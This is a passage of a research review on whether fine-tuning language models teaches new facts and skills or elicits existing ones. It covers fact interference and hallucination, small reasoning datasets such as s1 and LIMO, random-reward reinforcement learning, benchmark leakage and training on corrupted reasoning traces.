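Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on the seven relations that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with up to 14 on the main test. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a habit of giving answers that have no basis in what it knows.

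*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation of how such a habit could form. When a training question is unfamiliar, the model has no useful association between the question and the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess", a single probability distribution over answers that minimises the total loss on all the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

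The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another they were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers to its unfamiliar training questions. On trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels without matching them to unfamiliar questions, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity.

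This explains what a model says when it doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't easily explain why PaLM 2-S lost facts it had known well. Researchers have looked for an explanation of that loss in how models store facts.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. As soon as the models began to learn facts about these people, they became overconfident about people they had never seen. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on new people, knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on some of the original people did not cause this collapse.

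The researchers traced the damage to the feed-forward component in each layer, which processes each token separately and seems to hold much of a language model's factual memory. The patterns in the attention component, which moves information between tokens, stayed stable during fine-tuning. A toy network with no attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that new entries in the feed-forward memory were corrupting the old ones.

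In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained an existing model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on invented biographies of 2,000 people, so that they could be sure which facts it knew. They then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes. When every fact about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts of the same type fell by more than half. A few new facts did much less damage if the fine-tuning data also included known facts of that type.

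These models attended less to the person's name than a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts, and the weaker attention accompanied the errors. A penalty that kept the attention outputs close to their original values reduced the damage on facts of the same type, which suggests that attention was part of the cause. The conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' findings may be smaller than it looks. Dang and colleagues found that training on familiar facts strengthens attention to names, so some of the difference they measured could come from a gain that these models missed. The two teams also used very different models.

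In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested three possible explanations against each other: the model learns a habit of guessing, it runs out of capacity, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After it learned a million new facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by at most 4 points at any scale.

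The result favours interference, because a habit of guessing should have formed in both cases and a million facts use up capacity whatever the places are called. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the researchers made the names less realistic in steps by swapping in pieces of random identifiers. The loss fell from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, and finally 2.1 for pure identifiers. The loss was larger when the base model's internal representations of the names were more like those of real cities.

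Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which the chance of losing a stored fact rises as this ratio falls:

m / (η · √(S/d)).

Here m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representations. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the stored fact, so even many new facts do little harm if the overlap is close to zero. The formula also implies that accuracy should fall more on less secure facts, which have a smaller lead. This matches the results, in which accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and about 13 points on HighlyKnown facts.

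Interference is the best-supported explanation for the loss of familiar facts, while the blind guess explains how models respond to questions they could never answer. Neither explanation shows whether the lost facts were erased. Gekhman and colleagues counted erased facts and facts that the model still stored but failed to produce as the same kind of error. Dang and colleagues have some evidence that much of the knowledge survives. After training a model on new facts, they added a small amount of familiar material at the end. When this material made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Accuracy also recovered for types of fact that the added material did not cover, which would be hard to explain if training had erased those facts.

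### Remedies

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but it also stops the model from learning the new facts. Another is to train the model to say "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this by changing the answer to every Unknown question in the training set that was half Unknown. At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Further training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

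A developer who wants the format without the facts can restrict which weights change. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned 94.6% of the unfamiliar facts and scored 78.0% on familiar facts outside the training set. When only the attention weights could change, it learned 1.0% of the unfamiliar facts and scored 93.1%, while still answering 94.6% of the familiar training questions. The model could therefore learn the task while learning almost none of the unfamiliar facts, which supports the idea that these are separate changes. With two larger models, the researchers had to restrict training to a single part of the attention component to get this protection.

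If the developer wants the model to learn new facts, an obvious choice is replay, which mixes old material into the new. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replay reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse. Li and colleagues used replay in a second round of fine-tuning, on facts that had become MaybeKnown during the first, and report that the model acquired 24% more knowledge in the second round.

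Self-distillation worked better in Kaplan and colleagues' tests. They trained the model for one epoch on familiar facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on all the facts, with a penalty when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The drop in performance on familiar facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new ones. Penalties on changes to the weights were much less effective. With ordinary instruction data, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering the quality of the answers.

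Other remedies change the training text. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that filter out unfamiliar examples and methods that soften the training targets so that the model learns to be less certain. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each answer in a set of 3,468 instructions into separate claims, used five questions to test whether the base model could recall each claim, and had another model rewrite the answer without the claims that failed the test.

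After training on the rewritten answers, Qwen3 4B wrote biographies in which 56.2% of the claims had support in Wikipedia, up from 36.0%. Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. The model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 before training, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of familiar claims in the training answers. When all the claims were familiar, 51.8% of the model's biographical claims had support, compared with 39.5% when half were familiar and 39.1% when none were. Every version of the training set had the same 302 refusals, yet the model refused to write 214 biographies after training on only familiar claims, 13 when half were familiar and 4 when none were. This fits the account from Kang and colleagues. If the training answers never include unfamiliar details, the refusals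 are the model's main example of how to respond to an unfamiliar subject.

There is stronger evidence that paraphrasing helps teach a model facts than that it fixes the side effects. To make their model know a fact reliably, Dang and colleagues trained it on 50 rewordings of the fact before fine-tuning it on questions. A developer with enough text and computing power can do the same, but this is closer to further pretraining than to fine-tuning on a small set.

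### The case against a special difficulty with facts

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) argue that customising a model for a task and giving it new knowledge do not differ in kind. They begin with two experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that seem to show the opposite. In the first, they fine-tuned versions of the model, each on 500 to 700 chat exchanges in one of ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic. Another model then matched the answers to the tones with 96.3% accuracy. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its pretraining data ended. It correctly answered only 11% of questions about those events.

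Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab argue that the line between style and facts is hard to draw, which complicates the usual explanation that fine-tuning is good for style and bad for facts. A model can learn to write in British English, to write as a British person, to play an athlete competing for England, or to act as though England had won the World Cup. The last of these involves learning a fact about the world, yet no single step in the series looks like a change from style to knowledge.

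The two experiments also differed in several other ways. The tone experiment had much less to teach, used training examples that looked like the test, and involved no numbers. To separate these factors, the researchers created nearly 700 fine-tuned models and tested each on six tasks. They varied five things:

- the number of facts, which was 20, 200 or 4,000
- the type of fact, which was numerical, categorical or emotional
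- the subject, which was a real entity, a fictional one or a persona for the model to adopt
- the training format, including question-answer pairs, Wikipedia-style articles and worked reasoning
- the test, including direct questions, gaps to fill in an article and problems that needed the fact as one step

They gave each fact roughly 10,000 characters of training text and used only test questions that the model could answer reliably when the information was in its prompt.

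The format of the training data made a large difference. Question-answer pairs were usually the best training material, and articles were among the worst. Models trained on question-answer pairs even filled gaps in articles better than models trained on articles did. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the figure wrong, such as 912 donors when the answer was 578. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose, even though the amount of training rose with it. Models also did poorly when they had to use a new fact in the middle of a chain of reasoning, even when they had trained on similar problems.

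Facts about a persona were about as hard to learn as facts about a real or fictional entity. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab conclude that what people call knowledge injection is difficult because it tends to involve many facts, many numbers, and training text written as articles.

This is a good reason to distrust the 11% figure as a measure of what fine-tuning can teach. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between elicitation and teaching, because the grid did not vary whether the model already had the information. An invented detail about a fictional park ranger is as new to the model as one about a jellyfish, so it is not surprising that the two are equally hard to learn. Gekhman and colleagues did vary prior knowledge. They used only short question-answer pairs, with the same mix of relations in each set, and the model still fitted the Known examples much faster. Prior knowledge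 therefore matters even when the format and the amount of data are the same.

Tone may also be easy because Gemini had presumably read a great deal of sarcastic and formal writing, so the examples only had to indicate which to use. This would fit the elicitation view. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab put the information needed at about 5 bits, whereas the Wikipedia experiment required hundreds of separate facts. On this view, style and facts differ in degree, and the size of the difference depends on how much the model already has.

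### What slow learning shows

If a model learns unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, that is good evidence that it lacked them, provided the two sets match in format, type of fact and approximate size. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab showed that each of these can change the result. The evidence is better for a large set than for one fact, because a model can memorise a single new fact with very little training. This is also a problem for any rule that infers that a model already knew something because learning it took little computation.

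There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to skills. First, facts like these have to be learned one at a time, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help with another's. A thousand new facts therefore require about a thousand times as much information as one. But many problems can share the same method. If a model lacks a simple method, such as a rule for decoding a cipher, a few examples might be enough to teach it, and the model could then solve thousands of new problems. Fast learning would not show that it already had the method. Second, slow learning does not necessarily mean that a skill is new, since the later examples may only make an existing skill more reliable, as they may have done in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments.

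The second reason is that a worked example in an experiment on skills can contain the method that a new problem requires, so accuracy on new problems cannot be treated as a measure of what the model knew from pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues could treat accuracy on new questions this way because their training examples did not contain the answers or any way to work them out.

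## Competition mathematics from a thousand worked solutions

Competition mathematics is a harder test of the elicitation view than chat is, because every answer is right or wrong. In early 2025 two teams found that fine-tuning on about a thousand worked solutions could turn a mediocre solver of competition problems into a strong one. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, from models that were already good at this kind of reasoning.

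The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. Another test, MATH500, has 500 competition problems that are generally easier.

### Two small training sets

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that the 7B or 32B version of Qwen2.5 could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions from across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. They kept traces that ended in a wrong answer, because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A later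 version, s1.1, used traces from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 instead, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with tens of millions of problems. The researchers dropped any that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts, then kept those that a stronger reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. For the 2,125 problems that remained, they collected solutions from three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. They scored each solution with a simple formula that gave 30% of the weight to length and the rest to how often words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" appeared. The 800 highest-scoring solutions became the training set.

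Both teams compared their sets with others:

| Study | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | none | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| s1 | 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| s1 | the selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| s1 | all 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| LIMO | none | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | the top 400 | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| LIMO | the top 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
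| LIMO | the top 2,000 | 69.6% | 95.8% |
| LIMO | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% |

Later models far exceed these scores, but the comparisons between training sets are still informative. NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary step-by-step answers, and training on 100,000 of them made the model worse. If the examples had mainly been teaching mathematics, 100,000 solutions should have taught the model more than 800 did. The form of the solutions seems to have mattered more than how much mathematics they contained.

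Small differences in score are less reliable, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem, its score has a standard error of about 9 points. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that training on all 59,000 examples scores between 13 points lower and 20 points higher than training on the selected 1,000, so their experiment can't show that the other 58,000 were useless. The two teams also got scores 10 points apart for the same model before fine-tuning, using different test settings. Differences of this size can't explain a rise from 16.5% to 63.3%, but they could explain many of the smaller gaps in the table.

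More data probably helps. Ye and colleagues describe the gains beyond 800 examples as small, but the score rose another 6 points between 800 and 2,000. Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 72.6% for a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, and they say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match it. These averages don't show which problems needed the extra data, so it is unclear whether the later examples taught anything new, as it is with Raghavendra and colleagues' rising scores.

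### Longer answers

Both teams favoured long solutions. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation, and it can use what it has already written as a record of intermediate results. Some of the improvement might therefore come from writing more, with no change in mathematical skill.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning with a method called budget forcing. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the "Wait" and got three. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, although the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions. The added word contains no mathematics, so the gains came from skill the model already had.

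Extra computation alone did not bring the untrained model up to the level of the fine-tuned one. The researchers took up to 64 answers per question from the untrained model and chose the most common, but it still did worse. However, a majority vote is a poor test of whether a model has a latent skill. Suppose the untrained model gives the right answer in 5 of 64 attempts and one particular wrong answer in 20. The vote would go to the wrong answer, although Li and Liu would say that the right one was within the model's reach.

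Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and says the same experiment reveals that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Alibaba had already post-trained the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and some of the skill may have come from that stage.

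### The same traces in large and small models

If the examples contain the skill, a small model should be able to learn at least some of it from them. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested this with 29 traces from DeepSeek R1. Training on them recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples improved. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with their 800 examples. After training, the 3B version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME, the 32B version 63.3% and the 72B version 68.3%.

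Every model saw the same text, so something in the larger models must explain why they benefited more. Prior skill is an obvious candidate, which counts in favour of elicitation. Twenty-nine solutions also cover very little of the mathematics that a competition requires.

Ye and colleagues also compared two models of the same size, to separate the effect of knowledge from that of size. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same architecture as their main model, but its pretraining data was poorer, especially in mathematics and code. After training on the same 800 examples, it scored 9.2% on AIME and 65.2% on MATH500, while the main model scored 63.3% and 95.6%. This is better evidence than the comparison between models of different sizes, although the two models may also have differed in their post-training.

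Larger models might improve more because they have more weights to adjust, which could let them learn more from the same examples. But in the workshop paper, the 32B models still improved substantially with a rank-1 LoRA, the most compact kind, which has 0.03% as many trainable parameters. This suggests the smaller models didn't fail for lack of adjustable weights. Large models could still be better learners, because even a tiny correction can make use of everything else the model computes.

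The smaller models may also have learned the method but been unable to carry it out reliably. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish correctly about 90% of the time, but at 99% per step it will do so only 37% of the time. Training the less reliable model to write longer solutions could even lower its score. This would explain how the small models got better at predicting traces without getting better at solving problems. It would also mean that only part of the skill was latent in the large model. That model was already reliable at single steps, but the examples may have taught it to combine many steps and check its work.

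### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning can use even less data, because the model writes its own solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. At each step the model made 1,024 attempts, and a program rewarded those that gave the listed answer, 12.8.

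After training on the sail problem alone, the model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including the sail problem, gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Before this training, the model could already do most of the sail problem. It gave 12.7, which is more accurate than the listed answer, in 57.8% of 128 attempts.

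The scores by subject suggest that the model, more than the training data, set the limit on what it could do:

| MATH500 subject | Untrained | One algebra problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37.1% | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Prealgebra | 36.6% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Number theory | 24.2% | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Precalculus | 33.9% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Counting and probability | 31.6% | 63.2% | 68.4% |
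| Intermediate algebra | 43.3% | 62.9% | 57.7% |
| Geometry | 39.0% | 56.1% | 58.5% |

The number theory score more than tripled after training on one algebra problem, which can't teach number theory. Whether the model trained on one problem or 1,209, it ended up with similar strengths and weaknesses, and it still failed more than 40% of the geometry problems. For this table, the researchers used the saved version of each model that did best on MATH500, which somewhat inflates both sets of results.

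Much of the improvement on MATH500 came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses, and as many as 40% ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the grading program could read, right or wrong, training on the 1,209 problems raised the MATH500 score to 65.0%. This gain was about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On the harder AIME 2024, the format reward raised the score only from 6.7% to 8.3%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 17.1%.

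A prompt also produced most of the gain that reinforcement learning did. When the researchers showed the 7B version of the model the sail problem with a solution that the model had generated, its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the problem.

The effect was much smaller outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model, went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500 after training on the sail problem, and to 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better.

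### Random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Spurious Rewards* (ICML 2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something else.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse in these experiments. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

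A starting score that was too low may be part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat methods that need no training, such as showing the model a few examples, before anyone credits it with improving the model's reasoning. By that standard, much of the gain from random rewards corrects for a bad test set-up. The training still elicited a skill, but a better prompt would have revealed it too.

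It is also strange that random rewards push a model in a consistent direction. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing computer code, and its MATH500 answers are more often correct when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to over 90%.

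Other researchers doubt that clipping has a large enough effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives more weight to how good the model already is. A model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Both accounts depend on what the model could do before training.

### Leaked test problems

The model might instead have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards cause Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning. If this is right, the training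 brings out answers the model had already memorised.

Leakage is a serious problem for results on MATH500, and it could affect AIME 2024 too. Muennighoff's and Ye's teams both removed training examples that shared strings of words with the tests, but this didn't remove any test problems from Qwen's pretraining data. AIME 2024 took place before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so that data could have included its problems.

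AIME 2025 took place after the release. The first version of LIMO, which used 817 examples, scored 44.6% on it (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO* project page, 2025), compared with 57.1% on AIME 2024. The difference is about four problems and could be due to leakage, a harder exam or chance. Leakage can't explain the 44.6%, because the 2025 problems were unpublished when the model's pretraining ended.

### Mathematics late in pretraining

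Developers often finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text, often with a lot of mathematics. A model that has just been trained on competition-style problems might need only a few examples to bring out what it learned. Outsiders can't check this for Qwen, because Alibaba has not published its pretraining data, but they can for OLMo 2, an open model with public training data and saved versions from throughout its training.

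In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to these saved versions of the 7B model. They used synthetic arithmetic problems, so the model was unlikely to have seen the test problems. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Versions from later in pretraining improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Once mid-training began, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs.

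Scores before training did not predict these differences well. Two versions both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

The researchers then compared a version from the end of the main pretraining stage with one trained on 5 billion more tokens, all from mid-training, which added only about 0.1% to its earlier training data. They trained both versions on the same solutions with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the mid-trained version had written the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier version gained 2.9. The two versions were also the same size, so the difference must have come from the mid-training tokens.

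In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also replaced the instruction with random tokens, no run scored above 23%. The training text contained no mathematics to learn from, so the prompt must have brought out behaviour the model already had.

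These best runs make random rewards look more dependable than they are. In the comparison of the two versions, the mid-trained one also trained on solutions that the earlier version had written. Its best run gained 66.5 points, from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, and the other 15 averaged about 0.4. Random rewards contain no information about the right answers, but picking the best run by its test score uses such information. The focus on best runs may also help explain why earlier work found little benefit from random rewards in OLMo 2.

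Mathematics data added late in pretraining is therefore a well-supported explanation, at least for arithmetic, of why some models improve so much after so little fine-tuning. This explanation is compatible with elicitation, because the model has the skill before fine-tuning begins. But the skill may come from recent, deliberate training on similar tasks, and a model without that training may not improve from the same examples.

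## Training on wrong or corrupted reasoning

The gains from fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions don't show whether the model learned any mathematics from them. Researchers can test this by adding mistakes to the solutions. If the model learns mathematics from the solutions, it should improve much less when they are full of mistakes. If it improves almost as much, it must have learned something other than mathematics from them, such as how to lay out a long solution, which suggests that it already knew the mathematics.

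There is good evidence that models tolerate errors in their training traces, although how much they tolerate varies widely. It is harder to defend the conclusion that these models already had the skill, because models that start without it can tolerate errors too.

### Changing the content and changing the order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a detailed version of this test in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solve competition problems, and kept 4,618 traces that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that s1 and LIMO were also fine-tuned from, on these traces and on damaged versions of them.

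Some changes affected the content of individual steps. The researchers replaced some of the digits with random ones, so a line could read "1+1=3". They removed words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. They also trained the model on an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer.

Other changes affected what the paper calls structure, the way the steps follow from one another. A second model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, included a check or changed direction. The researchers then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces, but left the final write-up of each solution intact.

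| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.7 | 84.8 | 54.2 |
| correct | 40.0 | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| wrong final answers | 30.0 | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| all digits random | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| all keywords removed | 33.3 | 86.6 | 63.0 |
| all steps shuffled | 23.3 | 81.8 | 56.1 |
| all steps deleted | 13.3 | 79.2 | 49.5 |
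| all steps replaced | 10.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 |

The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2. Measured from 54.2, training on correct traces raised the average by 12.1 points, and training on traces with wrong answers raised it by 8.9, about three quarters as much.

Small gaps between the averages mean little, because two of the four tests have only 30 or 40 problems. Removing 20% of the keywords led to a lower average (62.3) than removing 50% (65.9), probably by chance. The damage from shuffling is more reliable evidence because it also appears on the 500 problems of MATH500, where the model trained on shuffled steps did worse than the untrained one.

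Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters to the learning process and that the content of individual steps matters very little. But the corrupted traces may have worked because much of their content was still there to learn. When the researchers replaced 70% of the digits, one replacement in ten happened to match the original, so 37% of digits were still right, while each of the nine wrong digits appeared only 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies and always chose the most probable digit could still choose the right one. When every digit was random, the right digit was no more common than any other, and the score fell to 2.7, from 62.0 with 70% replaced.

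Structure and content are also hard to separate. A trace built from other problems' steps is both out of order and about the wrong problems. A model trained on such traces would list a "Case 2" with no "Case 1", or propose a different approach without having tried one. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of the model's responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", with nothing yet to reconsider.

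The deletion results are the best evidence that correct content is not enough. With every step deleted, the training text was still a correct, fully explained solution, but the model scored lower than it had before training. Imitating the style of a reasoning model was not enough either. After training with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as before and wrote nine times as much, but averaged only 53.5.

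### Why a wrong answer can follow mostly right reasoning

A single miscalculation can give a long solution the wrong answer, but most of what a model would learn from that solution is still correct. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) checked by hand a sample of ten wrong-answer traces and ten right-answer traces from each of two models. Six of the wrong-answer traces from the first model and seven from the second had only minor problems. Four of the right-answer traces from the first model and two from the second were fundamentally flawed. One flawed trace, which counted the ways to choose a programme of four courses, set up two of its three cases wrongly but still reached the correct total of 9.

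The researchers had a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, write 64 solutions to each training problem. They then fine-tuned smaller models on its solutions with correct final answers, its solutions with wrong final answers, or solutions written by people. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the solutions with wrong answers were the most useful. Gemma 2 2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% after training on the larger model's correct solutions, and 40% after training on its wrong ones.

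The benefit was much smaller on competition mathematics. The model scored 17% after training on the human solutions, 19% after training on the wrong ones and 23% after training on the right ones. The untrained model scored 17% with four solved examples in its prompt, so training on the wrong solutions was barely better than prompting. All the scores for trained models are the best from each training run, so they are somewhat inflated.

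To test the effect of bad reasoning, Chandra and colleagues asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones in different proportions. The 2B model scored 23% when trained on no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were and 8% when all were. The untrained model scored 12% without examples in its prompt. The model could therefore learn from ordinary failed attempts, but not from reasoning that was wrong throughout.

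The researchers also suggest that wrong solutions can beat human ones because model-written text is easier for a model to learn from. At the start of training, the 2B model's loss on the model-written solutions, including the completely flawed ones, was about a third lower than on the human ones. Wording also affected the scores. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without adding anything or changing the mathematics, the 2B model's score rose from 17% to 20% and the 9B model's from 30% to 37%.

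Correctness mattered most on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The untrained models solved none of these puzzles without examples and at most 16% with four examples. Three small models solved between 16% and 21% after training on traces with wrong answers, and between 34% and 38% after training on traces with right answers. This fits the elicitation view quite well, since the content of the traces mattered more when the models had little skill to begin with. But Countdown also requires an exact sequence of operations, so there may be less to learn from a failed attempt.

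### Weak teachers and long traces

If the teacher is no better than the student, the student's improvement is hard to explain as copying. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, took traces from small models that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and used them to fine-tune larger models that had not. They compared the teachers' failed attempts with their successful ones. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test:

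| Student | Untrained student | Teacher | Teacher's own score | After wrong traces | After right traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 1.5B | 30.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 7B | 50.5 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9 | 14B | 54.7 | 55.9 | 59.8 |

Training on wrong traces produced 65% to 83% of the gain from training on right ones. The 7B result is the most striking. That student trained only on wrong traces from a teacher at its own level and finished 13 points above the teacher, so the extra ability can't have come from the teacher alone.

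Some of the gain, however, probably came from learning the answer format. Before training, the 7B student scored 14% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. After training on wrong traces it scored 36%, slightly better than after training on right ones. The comparison between wrong and right traces is also imperfect, because the researchers took only one attempt per problem. The two sets therefore covered different problems, and the wrong traces presumably came from harder ones.

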